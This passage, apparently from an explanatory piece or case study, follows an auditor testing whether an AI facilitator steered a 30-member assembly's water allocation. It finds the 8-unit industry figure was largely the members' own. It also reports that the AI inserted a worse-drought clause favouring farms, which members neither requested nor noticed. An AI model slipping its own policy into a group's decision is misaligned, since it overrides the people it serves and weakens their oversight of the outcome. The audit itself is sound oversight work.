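The factory owner has a case on the 8 units, because the figure is the model's default and nobody changed it in the draft. The ballots strengthen that case. Members had given industry an average of 14 units when they arrived, so they moved the full 6 units to the default, which would be a pull of 1.

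But their opinions on arrival don't show what they would have decided without AI. After the discussions, the briefing tables gave industry an average of 9 units and the AI tables gave it 8. So members who read about the cooling water and talked it over without an AI facilitator moved five sixths as far as those who had one. The remaining difference of one unit could be due to the facilitator or to chance, and five tables are too few to tell which.

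The auditor also has to rule out a slanted briefing, since every table relied on the same AI-written summary. She asks a hydrologist to compare its dozen pages with the original 400. The summary includes both the engineer's estimate that the factories could run on 8 units and the factories' objection that reusing the water would be expensive.

If the model had imposed the 8 units, the drafts should have kept that figure when the members' remarks changed, and most members should have struggled to say what would change their minds, but neither happened. The simplest explanation for all the evidence is that the model and the members reached the same figure from the same facts, and that the members left the draft unamended because it recorded what they had decided. The 8 units are the members' own decision, though the model may have shifted the figure by about one unit.

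The AI also substituted its judgment for the members' in the clause about a worse drought. The clause's only source in the transcripts is a remark about trees, which was about the ordinary ration, not a further shortage. Three different models write the clause, but they also write it when the transcripts call for everyone to share the loss, so their agreement reflects a shared default rather than the members' views. Hardly any members can say what would make them reconsider the rule. Although 26 members voted for the plan containing the clause, this doesn't show that they endorsed it, because they voted on the whole plan at once and most had apparently not noticed the clause.

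The clause may also matter more than the figure the factory owner complained about. If the supply fell to 60 units and everyone took the same percentage cut, the farms would get about 32 units. Under the clause, they would get 37, and households and industry together would get about 5 fewer than with equal cuts.

The auditor recommends that the authority carry out the division of the 70 units and suspend the final clause. The 30 members should come back for an evening to compare the clause with an equal cut and decide who loses water if the drought gets worse.
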